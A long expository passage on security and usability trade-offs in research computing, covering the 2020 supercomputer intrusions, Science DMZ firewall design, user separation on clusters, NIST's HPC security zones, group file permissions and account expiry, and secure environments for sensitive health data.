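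RHRK, Kaiserslautern's university computing centre, gave people who had used the compromised systems until 2 June to change their passwords or have their accounts locked (*World-wide attack on HPC infrastructure*, 2020). It also strongly urged everyone who used SSH to replace their private keys.

British research software engineers were already discussing two-factor login at a meeting on 26 May. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record a concern that this response was overkill and might "stymie research". The reply was that many researchers have accounts on several systems, so a second factor could help stop an attack on one from reaching the others.

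### How much to stop

The benefit of a total shutdown has to be measured against the next narrower stop, since the narrower stop may already provide most of the protection. Closing everything is worthwhile only if

*chance that the narrower stop fails × extra loss if it fails > extra cost of closing everything*

Los Alamos had already stopped all work with classified removable media on 15 July, the day before the full shutdown. If a thief had taken the two disks, also suspending administrators and people doing unclassified computing would hardly have helped to recover them or protect the others. The laser accident was a good reason to stop hazardous experiments too, but a stop limited to moderate-risk and high-risk work would have covered only 43 of the 384 activities. Nanos already had the information he needed to order that narrower stop on 16 July.

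The best argument for going further was that the same disregard for rules might exist anywhere in the laboratory, but supervisors could have met individually with office staff without suspending their work for up to a month. Before July, the federal site manager and the laboratory had discussed limited stand-downs at individual facilities but had not agreed on a plan. The laboratory also did not begin sorting its activities by risk until the day after it had stopped them. If it had sorted them beforehand, Nanos could more easily have ordered a partial stop.

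On 23 July the Energy Department ordered a narrower stop across all its sites, suspending work with the most sensitive classified removable media until each site had completed an inventory. Almost all resumed within six weeks, and the sites other than Los Alamos reported total costs of $13.2 million. Los Alamos's own, lower estimate for its stand-down was about nine times as much. The comparison is rough, because most sites estimated their costs, GAO could not verify them, and Los Alamos was also carrying out safety reviews. Even so, the narrower stop was a much cheaper way to check for missing disks.

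In Europe the case for closing whole machines was stronger. Bath first tried a narrower measure. On the evening of 12 May, when its administrator saw no sign that the intruders had gained full control, Davenport approved a block on outgoing connections from Balena. The block left the cluster available to its users but made it harder for an intruder to reach other centres from it. The next afternoon the administrator concluded that the intruders had compromised Balena, and the team took it offline about 21 hours after Davenport had approved the block.

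If intruders may have administrator powers, closing only the accounts known to be compromised is not safe. The intruders could open other users' files, and they may have altered the logs that would show which accounts they used. Leaving the machine open also puts other centres at risk. CERN's *Computer Security* describes a different attack, in which intruders mined cryptocurrency on dozens of servers at a physics computing site for months before anyone stopped them. Ten days offline does little harm compared with an intrusion of that kind, though nobody could know in May 2020 how likely one was.

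The decision was harder for centres that had found no intruder. Isambard, a regional supercomputer in the south-west of England, also went offline, although its team reported no evidence of access. Kaiserslautern published the exact locations of two suspicious files and advised administrators to shut down any system that contained them. Searching for these files could have given some reassurance, but a machine without them might still have been compromised, because the attackers could have used different names. The regional centres also withheld some of what they knew, and Davenport thought that universities without links to these centres were much worse off than Bath. A centre with less information has more reason to shut down completely, so sharing the evidence sooner might have allowed some centres to stay partly open.

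The centres also reopened before they were certain that the danger had passed. When Bath's team decided on 20 May how to reopen Balena, it still did not know how the intruders had gained administrator powers. The team had spent part of the outage trying to rebuild the cluster with a newer version of its operating system, then decided to use an updated copy of the old one. Balena came back on 22 May, after nine days offline. Some of that time was due to the machine being difficult to update, since emptying it of running jobs could take a week or more.

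Bath avoided a much larger disruption by limiting its password reset. Balena used the same passwords as the university's other services, so standard practice would have been to make all 25,000 users change them, just as the university was about to hold online examinations through its learning system for the first time. Davenport instead required new passwords only from people who had used Balena between 3 and 15 May, while the attack was under way. This spared nearly everyone, but it depended on identifying the exposed accounts correctly, and he later admitted that the team had not been as clear about this as it should have been.

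The Swiss university EPFL chose a similarly limited reset when it partly reopened its clusters after a security investigation in 2026. EPFL (2026) found 193 private SSH keys in users' home directories that could give access to the clusters, and it disabled them. The keys' owners had to log in with a password and install new ones. Disabling only those keys makes sense if the danger is that an intruder copied files from the cluster, because a private key kept only on a researcher's laptop would not have been copied. ARCHER had less reason to trust the remaining keys in 2020, because the attackers were logging in with credentials they had stolen elsewhere.

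## Where to put the firewall: research networks and shared clusters

A firewall inspects network traffic and blocks whatever its rules do not allow. It runs constantly, and most people behind it never notice it. Universities usually put one at the edge of the campus network to protect email, payroll and office computers. If scientific data has to pass through the same device, a transfer between distant laboratories can take weeks instead of hours.

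Moving a control can greatly change how much it hinders users. The Energy Sciences Network (ESnet), which links US Department of Energy laboratories, developed a way to move large data transfers outside the campus firewall. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research laboratory in Massachusetts, put a firewall between users inside its cluster.

### How a few lost packets slow a long transfer

Computers send data in packets, usually of about 1,500 bytes. Most scientific transfers use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which the receiver acknowledges packets and the sender resends any that go missing. *The Science DMZ* (Dart, Rotman and colleagues, 2013) explains why TCP is slow on networks that lose packets. TCP treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion, so the sender slows down sharply and then speeds up gradually. Recovery takes longer over greater distances because acknowledgements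 take longer to return.

They estimate the effect with a formula by Mathis and others:

*Maximum rate = segment size ÷ (round-trip time × √loss rate)*

The segment size is the amount of data in each packet. The round-trip time is the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. The loss rate is the share of packets that go missing. The formula doesn't include the link's capacity, so a faster link doesn't help once losses limit a transfer.

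In 2012 a failing part in an ESnet router was dropping one packet in 22,000. At that loss rate, a transfer with 1,460-byte segments and a round trip of 80 milliseconds, roughly the delay across the United States and back, would run at about 22 Mbit/s. That estimate comes from dividing the 11,680 bits in each segment by 0.08 seconds, which gives 146,000 bits per second, and multiplying by the square root of 22,000, about 148. Moving 10 terabytes would take about six weeks at that speed, compared with just over two hours on a 10 Gbit/s link with no losses.

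This happens because the classic version of TCP recovers slowly from packet loss. To fill that 10 Gbit/s link, the sender needs about 68,500 packets in transit at once. After a loss it halves this number, then adds one packet per round trip, so returning to full speed takes about 46 minutes. With one loss in 22,000 packets, a sender at full speed would lose about three packets in every round trip. According to the formula, the sender can sustain 10 Gbit/s only if the network loses at most about one packet in 4.7 billion.

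The formula describes a single connection, but transfer programs can open several at once. Newer versions of TCP also recover faster. With the larger, 9,000-byte packets that ESnet used in its tests, the rate would be about six times higher, but 10 terabytes would still take about a week.

The problem is hard to detect over short distances. With a round trip of one millisecond, the same loss rate allows about 1.7 Gbit/s, so a test within the campus may show nothing wrong. The faulty ESnet router lost only 37 of roughly 813,000 packets a second, and its own error monitoring did not report them. Engineers noticed the fault only because they were measuring packet loss with a separate tool. Dart and colleagues add that many scientists don't know what speed to expect, so they don't know when to report a slow transfer.

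### Moving transfers out from behind the firewall

A firewall that is working correctly can also cause these losses. A transfer that averages 200 Mbit/s from a computer with a 1 Gbit/s connection consists of bursts close to 1 Gbit/s with pauses between them. Many firewalls divide their work among several slower processors, which suits an office with many small connections. But a burst from one fast scientific computer can arrive faster than one of those processors can handle. The firewall stores the excess in memory and drops packets if the memory fills up.

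The Science DMZ avoids this by giving large transfers their own part of the network, close to where the campus joins the outside network, so that the data passes through as few devices as possible. (DMZ stands for "demilitarised zone", an area that outsiders can reach but that is separate from the internal network.) Dedicated computers called data transfer nodes send and receive the files. They run little besides transfer programs, and have no email or document editors.

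The router in front of these nodes enforces access control lists instead of a firewall. These lists specify which addresses may connect and to which ports, the numbered entry points for different programs. An intrusion detection system watches for attacks, and test machines continually measure speed and packet loss. Email, payroll and the rest of the campus stay behind the ordinary firewall. Local researchers reach the transfer nodes through that firewall, but TCP recovers quickly from lost packets over such a short distance.

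### Before and after

Dart and colleagues report the largest gain at the Boulder laboratory of NOAA, the US weather agency. Its researchers had rerun decades of weather forecasts at NERSC in California and wanted to bring back about 170 terabytes of results. Data reached a server behind NOAA's firewall at 1–2 MB/s, so the transfer would have taken about three to five years. The team set up a dedicated transfer node on a path that avoided the firewall. The node received 239.5 gigabytes in just over ten minutes, or about 395 MB/s. At that rate the 170 terabytes would take five days. The team changed the computer, the transfer software and the network path at the same time, so the firewall's share of the nearly 200-fold gain is unknown.

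Researchers studying carbon-14 waited more than a working day to transfer a single 33-gigabyte file between NERSC and Oak Ridge. After both centres installed data transfer nodes in 2009, the researchers reached 200 MB/s and moved 40 terabytes in less than three days. This case mainly supports using dedicated machines, since the paper does not attribute the earlier delay to a firewall.

The clearest evidence against a firewall comes from Pennsylvania State University, which housed computers for a transport research institute at Virginia Tech and was required by policy to put a firewall in front of them. The computers had 1 Gbit/s connections, but users got only about 50 Mbit/s, although engineers found no packet loss. A security setting on the firewall was holding the TCP window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit before it must wait for an acknowledgement, at 64 kilobytes. With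 a round trip of 10 milliseconds, that window limited transfers to about 52 Mbit/s. Filling the link required a window of 1.25 megabytes.

When the engineers turned that setting off, incoming transfers became nearly five times as fast and outgoing transfers nearly twelve times as fast. Other users in the engineering college also benefited. The engineers changed nothing else, so it is reasonable to attribute the gain to that setting. They kept the firewall, so the fix was much cheaper than building a new network zone. The paper does not discuss what protection, if any, the college lost.

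Putting a research network outside the firewall doesn't always keep transfers fast. The University of Colorado had such a network, but transfers slowed as physicists connected more computers to it. Several 1 Gbit/s connections fed one 10 Gbit/s connection through a switch that dropped packets under heavy load. New hardware did not solve the problem at first. Speeds returned to nearly the maximum only after the manufacturer supplied a fix and the university changed the network's layout.

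Dart and several co-authors worked for ESnet, and they chose these cases to illustrate their own design. The formula makes large gains plausible, but four successes do not show how much a typical university would gain. The design also shifts some of the burden from researchers to network staff and funders. Someone has to buy the equipment and tune the transfer nodes, and Dart and colleagues say the tuning can take small research groups a lot of time. A National Science Foundation programme created in 2012 had paid for about 20 Science DMZs by the time they wrote.

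### Is it safe to bypass the firewall?

Attackers anywhere on the internet can reach a transfer node outside the firewall, and it may give them access to valuable data. At many supercomputing centres, the transfer nodes connect directly to the supercomputer's file system so that users don't have to copy everything twice. In NIST's guide *High-Performance Computing Security*, Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) warn that a rogue machine that can attach itself to such a file system has complete control of the data there. An intruder who took over a transfer node could therefore do far more damage than one who took over an office computer.

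Dart and colleagues reply that a firewall would add very little protection for these machines. When a researcher needs to run a transfer program through a firewall, the administrator asks which addresses and ports it uses and configures the firewall to allow that traffic. The firewall does not then examine the contents in depth, and a router can enforce the same rule without slowing the transfer. A machine that runs only a few programs also has fewer flaws for attackers to exploit.

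This is convincing as long as the transfer node does only one job. If a research group adds a website or starts using the node for general computing, the node loses much of the protection that came from running so few programs. The address rules are also easier to write for two laboratories that exchange data regularly than for a service open to researchers anywhere. Neither the router nor a firewall configured this way would stop an intruder who logs in from an approved address with stolen credentials. The paper gives no figures for break-ins, so its reply depends on how administrators configure firewalls in practice.

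*The Medical Science DMZ* (Peisert, Dart and colleagues, 2018) extended the design to sensitive medical data at speeds of 10 to 100 Gbit/s and above. The extended design combines intrusion detection with packet-filter firewalls, a simple kind that checks packets' sources and destinations. According to Berkeley Lab's *Medical Science DMZ* page, it also uses physical and administrative safeguards. Hospitals and universities can therefore avoid the slow inspection without giving up filtering or the other protections that privacy law requires.

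In *The Science DMZ Architecture and Security*, ESnet now describes its design as accepted best practice. NIST's guide gives some independent support for that claim. Guo and colleagues note that data transfer nodes often use a Science DMZ instead of a firewall that all traffic must pass through, because such a firewall would hurt performance.

### Separating users inside a cluster

A firewall at the edge of the network doesn't protect users of a cluster from one another. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre tried to make each user feel like the only person on the machine. Almost all its users write or modify software, but few are trained programmers, and the first version of a program is likely to have security flaws. The centre considered making users' software safer but decided that there was too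 much of it and that new users arrived too often, so it changed the cluster instead.

| Part of the cluster | Usual arrangement | Lincoln Laboratory's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Processes (running programs) | Users can list everyone's programs and the commands that started them | Users see only their own |
| Scheduler | Users can see everyone's jobs, and several users may share a compute node | Users see only their own jobs, and each compute node serves one user at a time |
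| Files | Owners decide who may read their files | Owners can share only through an approved project group |
| Network | Any program can try to connect to any other | Both programs must belong to the same user or to an agreed group |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) | Memory may still hold the last user's data | Only the assigned user has access, and the system clears the memory after each job |

Some of these changes barely inconvenience users. Hiding other people's processes keeps their file names and commands private and gives each user a shorter list to search. It also protected the centre from a flaw in Slurm, a widely used scheduler, before the flaw was announced.

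Giving each compute node to one user has a clearer drawback, because it can leave processor cores idle. In a hypothetical case where a user's jobs occupy 4 of a node's 48 cores, nobody else can use the other 44. The centre lets the same user's other jobs run on those cores, which wastes less capacity than reserving a whole node for every small job. In return, a job that uses up a node's memory can crash only its owner's other jobs. Prout and colleagues do not report how much capacity remains idle.

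The separation also limits what a thief can do with a stolen account. The thief can log in only to compute nodes where that account has a job running, and cannot read files that other users would otherwise have carelessly left open to everyone. Intruders with administrator powers, like those at Bath in 2020, could turn these protections off. Some smaller gaps remain even for ordinary users, who can still see the names of one another's files in shared temporary directories.

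### A firewall that checks who is connecting

Separating users on the network was harder. Suppose a researcher starts a database on a compute node so that her other programs can use it. On many clusters, another user's program can try to connect to it too. An ordinary firewall filters by address and port, but the scheduler may place her database on any node, and she may choose almost any port. Another user may also be working on the same node. The database therefore has to check who is connecting. Its developers must have included such a check, and she must configure it correctly, for example by setting up digital certificates.

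In *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall*, Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2016) moved this check into the cluster's operating system. When a program tries to open a connection, the firewall holds the first packet and queries the computers at both ends to find out which user and groups each program belongs to. It allows the connection if the same user owns both programs, or if the connecting user belongs to the receiving program's main group. Standard system services are exempt. Once the firewall has approved a connection, later packets pass without another check.

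Users do not have to change their code or set up certificates to keep other users out. They also no longer risk mixing up their data if two of them accidentally choose the same port. The centre's staff could also install outside software without adding security features to it.

Prout and colleagues measured the delay the firewall added on a cluster with 10 Gbit/s connections and found no perceptible difference for large transfers. They then tested the opposite extreme, opening thousands of new connections and sending a single byte through each. This took about 90% longer with the firewall when the test program used one to seven threads (parallel streams of work), and the delay grew considerably with eight or more. An optional add-on that identified connections in advance reduced the extra time to about 35% for one to five threads, but it did not help above eight.

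A simulation that opens a few connections and keeps them open would therefore lose almost no time. A program that constantly opens new ones could lose much more, though probably less than 90% of its total running time, since most programs do more than send single bytes. The firewall also sometimes dropped legitimate packets when programs using UDP, a simpler protocol than TCP, sent a message and closed before it could identify them.

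This method adds little overhead to large transfers because it checks only the start of each connection, whereas a conventional campus firewall has to handle every packet. Dart and colleagues suggested a similar approach for the Science DMZ, with an intrusion detection system that would examine the start of a connection and let the rest bypass it. Neither method can detect an attack that begins after the connection has been approved.

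### What becomes harder to share

Before a user at Lincoln Laboratory can share a file with a colleague, staff must create a project group, and a "data steward", usually the project leader, must approve its members. The user cannot make the file readable to everyone on the cluster instead. To share a running database, she must use an extra command to switch her session to the project's group before starting the database. Building a container, a package that holds a program and the other software it needs, requires administrator powers, so users must do it on their own computers.

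The restrictions also hindered support staff, who need to see users' programs to find out why a job has failed and sometimes need to publish a dataset for everyone. The centre wrote two tools that let selected staff, but not ordinary users, bypass the relevant restrictions without becoming full administrators.

Prout and colleagues admit that some users may find project groups bureaucratic, but argue that setting one up teaches people about licences and how to handle data properly. That is a good reason to require a group for confidential or licensed data, but a weak one when a student just wants to share a short plotting script. The same rules would be more disruptive at universities where colleagues rely on informal file sharing.

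The centre's staff believe the changes have made the system easier to use as well as safer. They are judging their own work, and they report no user survey or number of group requests. They report how much the firewall delays programs, but not how long people wait for permission to collaborate.

### NIST's four zones

NIST's guidance also supports placing different controls in different parts of a system. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues divide a high-performance computing system into four zones and advise against "one size fits all" security. NIST announced the final version of a companion document, SP 800-234, on 4 May 2026 (*High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*). In it, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapt 60 controls from NIST's standard list for moderate-risk systems to suit supercomputers. The standard list has 287 controls (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025, *High-Performance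 Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, the public draft of SP 800-234), so most needed no special treatment.

The draft sets out how the rules should differ between zones:

| Zone | Contents | Who may log in | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, web portals, data transfer nodes | All authorised users | A second factor on entry, then long sessions |
| Computing | Compute nodes | Administrators, and users whose jobs the scheduler has placed there | No automatic logout while a job is running |
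| Data storage | File systems and archives | Administrators | Access to files from other zones without another login |
| Management | Scheduler, system settings, logs | Administrators | None directly, since users have no reason to enter |

Many of the changes relax rules that work well in offices, such as logging out inactive users. A researcher may be inactive because one compute node is waiting for another to finish, and logging her out could leave the job hanging. According to the draft, centres often let users stay logged in indefinitely. The draft also says that encrypting all traffic inside a supercomputer may not be practical, and suggests using private networks that outsiders cannot reach instead.

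For large transfers, the draft suggests that security tools could inspect a copy of the data while the original continues at full speed. This avoids the delays that Dart and colleagues described, but the tools may raise an alarm only after harmful data has arrived. A centre has to decide whether it can respond quickly enough to accept that risk.

Applying the same security rule to every machine can slow a cluster considerably. Prout, Reuther and colleagues report that security patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, reduced performance by 15–40%. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues recommend measuring such losses before deciding whether they are acceptable. A centre could then accept a slower login node, which many people share and outsiders can attack, but look for another way to protect its compute nodes.

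NIST's zones do not determine how strictly a centre should separate its users. The draft requires centres to limit users to their assigned compute nodes, as Lincoln Laboratory does, but says that a system shared by several organisations may need further rules of its own. Prout and Reuther also helped write NIST's guidance, so its similarity to their system is not independent evidence that their approach is right.

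NIST is extending the four zones to the data centres that train and run AI models. The draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026) gives the access zone much greater responsibilities than it has on a research cluster. It also notes that the storage systems may share models with outside parties, so controls on what leaves the data centre matter as well as controls on who gets in.

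## File permissions and group accounts on university clusters

On many university clusters, the head of a research group decides who may use its files and processors, but an administrator has to make the changes. For *It's almost like Frankenstein*, Nath, Soneji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 researchers and 10 administrators from 11 universities and one national laboratory between August 2023 and June 2024. The interviews lasted 52 minutes on average.

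The interviews are good evidence of how permissions cause trouble, but they can't show how common the trouble is or how many hours people lose to it. The sample is small, and almost everyone in it worked in the United States. Participants described their own habits, and nobody timed their requests for access. Both researchers and administrators were interviewed at only three institutions, which is too few to compare their accounts of the same cluster.

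### How groups share files and processors

Most clusters run Linux, which uses Unix file permissions. Every file has one owner and one group. The owner, the group's members and everyone else each have separate rights to read, change or run the file, and the owner can alter those rights. Anyone with permission to write to a shared directory can normally delete files in it, including other people's.

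Research groups often keep their data in a shared group directory. Seven of the ten administrators put everyone who works for the same faculty member into one Unix group. A student needs a faculty sponsor to get an account, but the cluster then treats an undergraduate who stays for one semester just like a permanent researcher.

A single group gives all its members the same access. Suppose a laboratory keeps ten datasets in a directory that its group can read, and a visitor needs one of them. Adding him to the group lets him read all ten, while making that one dataset readable by everyone exposes it to strangers on the cluster. A second group for that dataset would avoid both problems, but normally only an administrator can create one. The owner may also be able to attach a list of extra users to a file, though one administrator said that research systems have limited support for such lists.

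A job scheduler such as Slurm controls access to processors separately. Clusters divide their compute nodes into partitions, and the scheduler's settings specify which groups and accounts may run jobs on each one. Under the "condo model", a research group buys hardware for the cluster and gets priority on it, while others use it when it is idle. Even when a group has bought hardware, its head usually has to send the administrators a support ticket to have a student added to the list of permitted users.

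### Trust instead of rules

Twelve of the 14 researchers said that trust and mutual understanding, rather than formal policy, governed access within their teams. One had restricted all his folders at first and later opened them to everyone. Relying on trust is reasonable in a small team, because it saves paperwork and colleagues rarely mean each other harm, but it does not prevent accidents. One researcher needed only one of the 64 directories in each simulation and worried about deleting the other 63 by mistake. Another could open his professor's and colleagues' folders, and thought it very likely that someone could delete another person's data.

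*'It's Problematic but I'm not Concerned'* (Wang, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) found similar attitudes to passwords at a large American university. Of the 23 employees interviewed, 17 shared accounts, although some did so through an approved password manager. They trusted their colleagues, saw little risk and put their work before security. In the cluster study, one researcher's team of five shared a single account and competed for its computing time. File permissions are useless within such a team because all its members use the same account. If one of them leaves, the other four need a new password.

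Default settings matter a great deal if people rarely change them. *A distributed file system for a wide-area high performance computing infrastructure* (2010) gives a rare count from a TACC cluster that made new directories private. Only one of 1,964 users had given a group permission to read and write in their directory. The paper presents this as evidence that computational scientists seldom share files, but some of them may have shared data elsewhere or not known how to change the setting. Five researchers in the later interviews described the opposite default, broad permissions that unintentionally exposed project data. A private default protects people who never think about permissions, but it makes some extra work for those who want to share.

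### Extra work and less security

One group in the study wanted to share some datasets with a temporary collaborator. The administrators told the group to copy the datasets into a directory for him. The group then discovered that he could open every other directory in its folder, and it had still not solved the problem when Nath and colleagues interviewed a member.

A different group was worried about accidental deletion, so it backed up its data to Amazon and shared it with its members from there. The researcher who described this was happy with it, and the backup does protect against losing the only copy. But the group now has to control access in two places, and the cluster's administrators can help with only one.

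Managing access to processors also caused delays. One researcher had to file a ticket whenever the group wanted to add someone to its partition. Another learned that everyone in the laboratory would get access to a partition, but would have preferred the group's head to choose who got it. A third said that overworked support staff sometimes took weeks to reply, although a researcher elsewhere said the support staff there were fast.

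These cases do not fit well with NIST's rule of thumb that ease of use trades off directly against security. The group with the temporary collaborator did extra work and still exposed its data. A permission covering only the shared datasets would have saved the copying and kept everything else private. The trade-off applies once a centre has the best control it can get and can only make it stricter or looser, and these centres had not reached that point. The compliance budget would also predict the use of Amazon to get around a clumsy control, since that took less effort than waiting for a better control.

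Some researchers turned to their own machines for reasons other than permissions. One team ran its own servers because it thought the university was wasting GPU capacity. Another researcher used local machines because users could not install certain Python packages on the university server. A third paid for a private partition to get ahead of the queue. The first two moved work outside the centre's access controls. Long queues and missing software can therefore weaken security too. Only five of the 14 researchers were unhappy with their clusters overall.

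### Removing people who leave

Groups usually removed a member's access only when the person graduated or no longer needed it, and sometimes not even then. "Sometimes my PI [principal investigator, or group head] forgets," one researcher said. Others said that former members could keep using the cluster, in one case until the university closed their email accounts. The researcher who reported that case could have asked the centre to end access sooner, but found this hard to keep up because it was not automatic.

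The administrators had the same experience. One said that people remember to add users but hardly ever remember to remove them. As Saltzer and Schroeder would have expected, a new student who lacks access will complain on her first day, but a former student has no reason to report that she still has it.

An administrator may have to remove the same person in several places. *Literature Review and Implementation Overview* (2020), which describes a cluster for teaching and research, explains that Slurm keeps user accounts separate from the operating system's and could not make them expire automatically. An administrator's comparison of such patched-together systems to Frankenstein gave the interview study its title.

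Oak Ridge National Laboratory avoids duplicate account setup by recording each project and its members in one database, which supplies more than 30 systems with their Unix groups, directories and scheduler settings. Barlow (2025), in *Employing a Software-Driven Approach to Scalable HPC System Management*, says that setting up users and groups by hand causes errors and delays urgent changes, such as ending someone's access. Barlow's slides give no figures for the time saved or how much sooner access now ends.

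*A lightweight analysis farm for fundamental physics experiments* (2025) describes a prototype cluster that checks a central identity service at every login and updates the user's groups to match. Users the service no longer lists cannot log in. This removes the duplicate records, but someone still has to enter each departure in the identity service.

### Finer permissions and leftover access

Nath and colleagues recommend clearer rules about who owns each resource and more powers for group heads and their members. They also recommend ending access automatically when a project, role or task ends, and using a single system to manage files and processors. Five of them then built a prototype called CLEARS. *Towards Collaboration-Aware Resource Sharing in Research Computing Infrastructures* (Nath, Soneji and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the prototype on invented users.

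CLEARS attaches each permission to a project and to a particular set of its members. If Alex shares a dataset with Bailey and Cathy, the permission belongs to those three. Adding Drew moves the permission to a set of four, and removing Drew moves it back to the original three. Only a resource's owner can share it, and only with people on the same project. If someone leaves or the project ends, CLEARS deletes the permissions that depended on that person's membership or on the project.

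The test had six users, two overlapping projects and ten resources. After each event, every user tried to open every resource, making 60 requests. The table compares how many should have succeeded with how many did under three existing methods, assuming that nobody manually updated access when people left.

| Stage of the test | Correct number | One group per project | Groups plus sharing between individuals | A separate role for each resource |
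|---|---|---|---|---|
| After five rounds of sharing | 21 | 27 | 21 | 21 |
| After three rounds of withdrawing access | 16 | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| After one member leaves | 14 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| After both projects end | 10 | 10 | 15 | 16 |

Project groups gave too many people access while work was under way. They also locked out Bob, who should have kept his access, because the owner could not revoke two members' access to a folder without revoking everyone's. So in this test too, the coarse control was both less secure and less convenient.

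Separate roles let owners choose exactly whom to admit, and the number of permissions was correct until people began to leave. After both projects ended, six permissions that should have been removed remained under separate roles, while none remained under the coarser project groups. Deleting a group removes all the access its members had through it, but individual permissions have to be found and withdrawn one at a time. Giving researchers finer permissions without automatic removal could therefore leave more former members with access.

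CLEARS matched the correct number at every stage. But its designers chose the requirements used in the test, and the total could still match if one wrongful refusal and one wrongful admission cancelled out. In a larger simulation of up to 100 users and 100 resources, each change took about 0.3 seconds on average. The designers have not yet tried CLEARS on a working cluster or with real users.

Automatic removal can also hurt the people who stay. When a user called Dave left a project in the test, CLEARS deleted two permissions, both of which gave colleagues access to Dave's directory. The designers counted this as correct, but in a real laboratory those colleagues might still have been analysing his results.

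### Letting groups manage their own members

The University of Delaware's *Account Audit Portal* describes periodic audits in which each group's contacts must decide whether to keep or remove each member. When they remove someone, they can delete that person's files or transfer them to a colleague or the whole group. They can also have the system change the permissions, since the new owners might otherwise be unable to open the files.

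Several universities use ColdFront, an open-source web portal through which group heads request resources and manage their projects. Nath and colleagues praise its ease of use but say it needs more detailed access controls. Some versions already offer finer control than a single group for everything. At Northwestern University, project managers can give a member access to only some of a project's resources, according to the university's *ColdFront User Management*. This would help with a temporary collaborator if the group had set up the shared data as a separate resource.

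Group heads are not always available, and one researcher in the study feared bottlenecks if a single person has to grant all access. The University at Buffalo lets heads appoint managers who have the same powers as the head to add and remove users. NCSA's *Group/Project Member Management* describes a similar system of delegates at NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Both systems let a new student get access while the professor is away.

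The administrators objected to delegation mainly because many faculty members seldom use the clusters and might configure access wrongly. A web page that lists members by name should prevent some of these errors, because nobody has to type permission commands, but a manager could still put someone in the wrong group.

Yearly reviews are the usual remedy for group heads who forget to remove former members. The New England Research Cloud (NERC) requires one every 365 days, but according to its *Project and Individual Allocation Annual Review Process*, ColdFront does not notify group heads when a review is due. They see the reminder only when they open the project's page, which a head who has forgotten about a former student may well forget to do. Clemson University gives project owners a stronger reason to act, because they cannot request or renew resources during the review period. They must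 also remove anyone who has stopped working on the project.

Under Southern Methodist University's *Project Reviews and Allocation Renewals*, a group's continued access depends on its yearly review, so students could lose access because their professor was too busy to complete a form. *Self-Service Account Management and Provisioning for High-Performance Computing* (Godat and LaGrone, 2025) describes the university's experience with ColdFront, including its effect on administrators' workload, but the abstract has no figures. A centre could fairly easily measure the effects on both security and usability by comparing the dates when people left with the dates when their access ended, and by recording how long new members waited for access.

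Even if everyone completes the annual review on time, a former member keeps access for six months on average, assuming departures are spread evenly over the year and nobody acts sooner. Holding the review just after students graduate would shorten this delay without giving group heads more work.

If a person's access is given an expiry date when they join, nobody has to remember to remove it later. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) describes this arrangement for Britain's Isambard machines, where access ends on expiry or earlier on request, and ordinary researchers cannot invite others. A date set too early will cut off someone who is still working, but they will notice at once, and a warning a few weeks beforehand would give the group's head time to extend their access.

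## Secure environments for sensitive research data

File permissions control who can open a file, but anyone who can read a file can usually copy it. Many organisations that hold patient records have therefore stopped sending them to researchers, who instead log in to a secure environment and analyse the data there. In Britain, these environments are usually called "trusted research environments" or "data safe havens".

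The older practice is to remove names and other identifying details from the data and send researchers the rest. Arenas, Atkins and colleagues (2019), in *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, from the Alan Turing Institute, explain how this can fail. A patient's name may remain in a doctor's free-text notes or inside a scanned image, and someone may be able to identify patients by combining the dataset with another.

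In a secure environment, the researcher works through a remote desktop, which shows her the screen of a distant computer while the files stay there. She can't reach the internet from inside the environment, she can install only vetted software, and somebody checks her results before they leave. In *Common governance model*, Torabi, Orton and colleagues (2023) present these environments as a way to apply the "five safes", a framework that covers projects, people, settings, data and outputs.

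### Waiting for the data

A hypothetical analyst at an English university wants to tabulate hospital readmissions by age and district among people with a rare heart condition. Her longest wait will probably come before she logs in. Health research in England and Wales generally needs an approval that took a median of 70 days in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *HRA and HCRW Approval*. For non-commercial studies, the median was 71 days in the first three months of 2026. This approval does not give her any data, because each organisation that holds the records decides separately whether to grant access.

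Two studies of congenital heart disease show how long the whole process can take. Both linked several national datasets, and together they needed approvals from 12 regulators. Julie Taylor, who worked on the studies at University College London, published a summary in the International Journal of Population Data Science (2026).

| | LAUNCHES | CHAMPION, which reused LAUNCHES data |
|---|---|---|
| Forms to set up the study | 39 | 44 |
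| Time | Two and a half years to receive the data | Nearly two years for initial approvals, then 18 months for new or updated data |
| Data access costs | £55,650 | £24,456 for the updates |
| Forms for later renewals and amendments | 75 | 92 |

The researchers had expected the second study to be simpler because it reused data from the first. The two studies needed 83 forms to set up and 167 to maintain, so counting forms only until the data arrived would have missed two-thirds of the paperwork.

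These were unusually complicated studies, and a project using one dataset in one environment should need far fewer approvals. The figures also come from the people who filled in the forms. Some of the delay had little to do with protecting patients. Regulators repeatedly asked for similar information, responsibility for some datasets moved between organisations, and some data contained errors when it arrived. Taylor and her colleagues suggest that regulators share application forms and provide sample datasets so that researchers can catch errors earlier; neither change would weaken the protection.

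Using more than one secure environment adds further delays. Van Hemert, Kavoussanakis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the challenges researchers face in accessing sensitive data*, ran a study across two national environments, one Scottish and one run by the Office for National Statistics. Some approvals had to come one after another, and the environments had different, partly duplicated procedures for accrediting researchers. The most notable delay came from agreeing on a data-linkage plan that satisfied both environments. They do not say how many weeks each step took, but as a hypothetical example, two 70-day reviews would take 140 days in sequence and 70 days in parallel, with the same scrutiny.

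Researchers may also have to pay for the environment itself. Understanding Patient Data (2024) reported that CPRD, which supplies anonymised British patient records, had spent an estimated £4.5 million on its environment and was recovering the money through licence fees. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes data access in the UK as manual and opaque, and wants the standards for accrediting these environments to cover usability as well as security.

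### Working without the internet

Once the analyst's project has its approvals, it enters an environment that Arenas and colleagues would call Tier 3, the second strictest of their five levels. The data owner uploads the records directly, using temporary write-only access. Nobody may analyse them until three people have agreed how sensitive the work is. The analyst must also complete training, and both the project manager and the data owner's representative must approve her as a team member.

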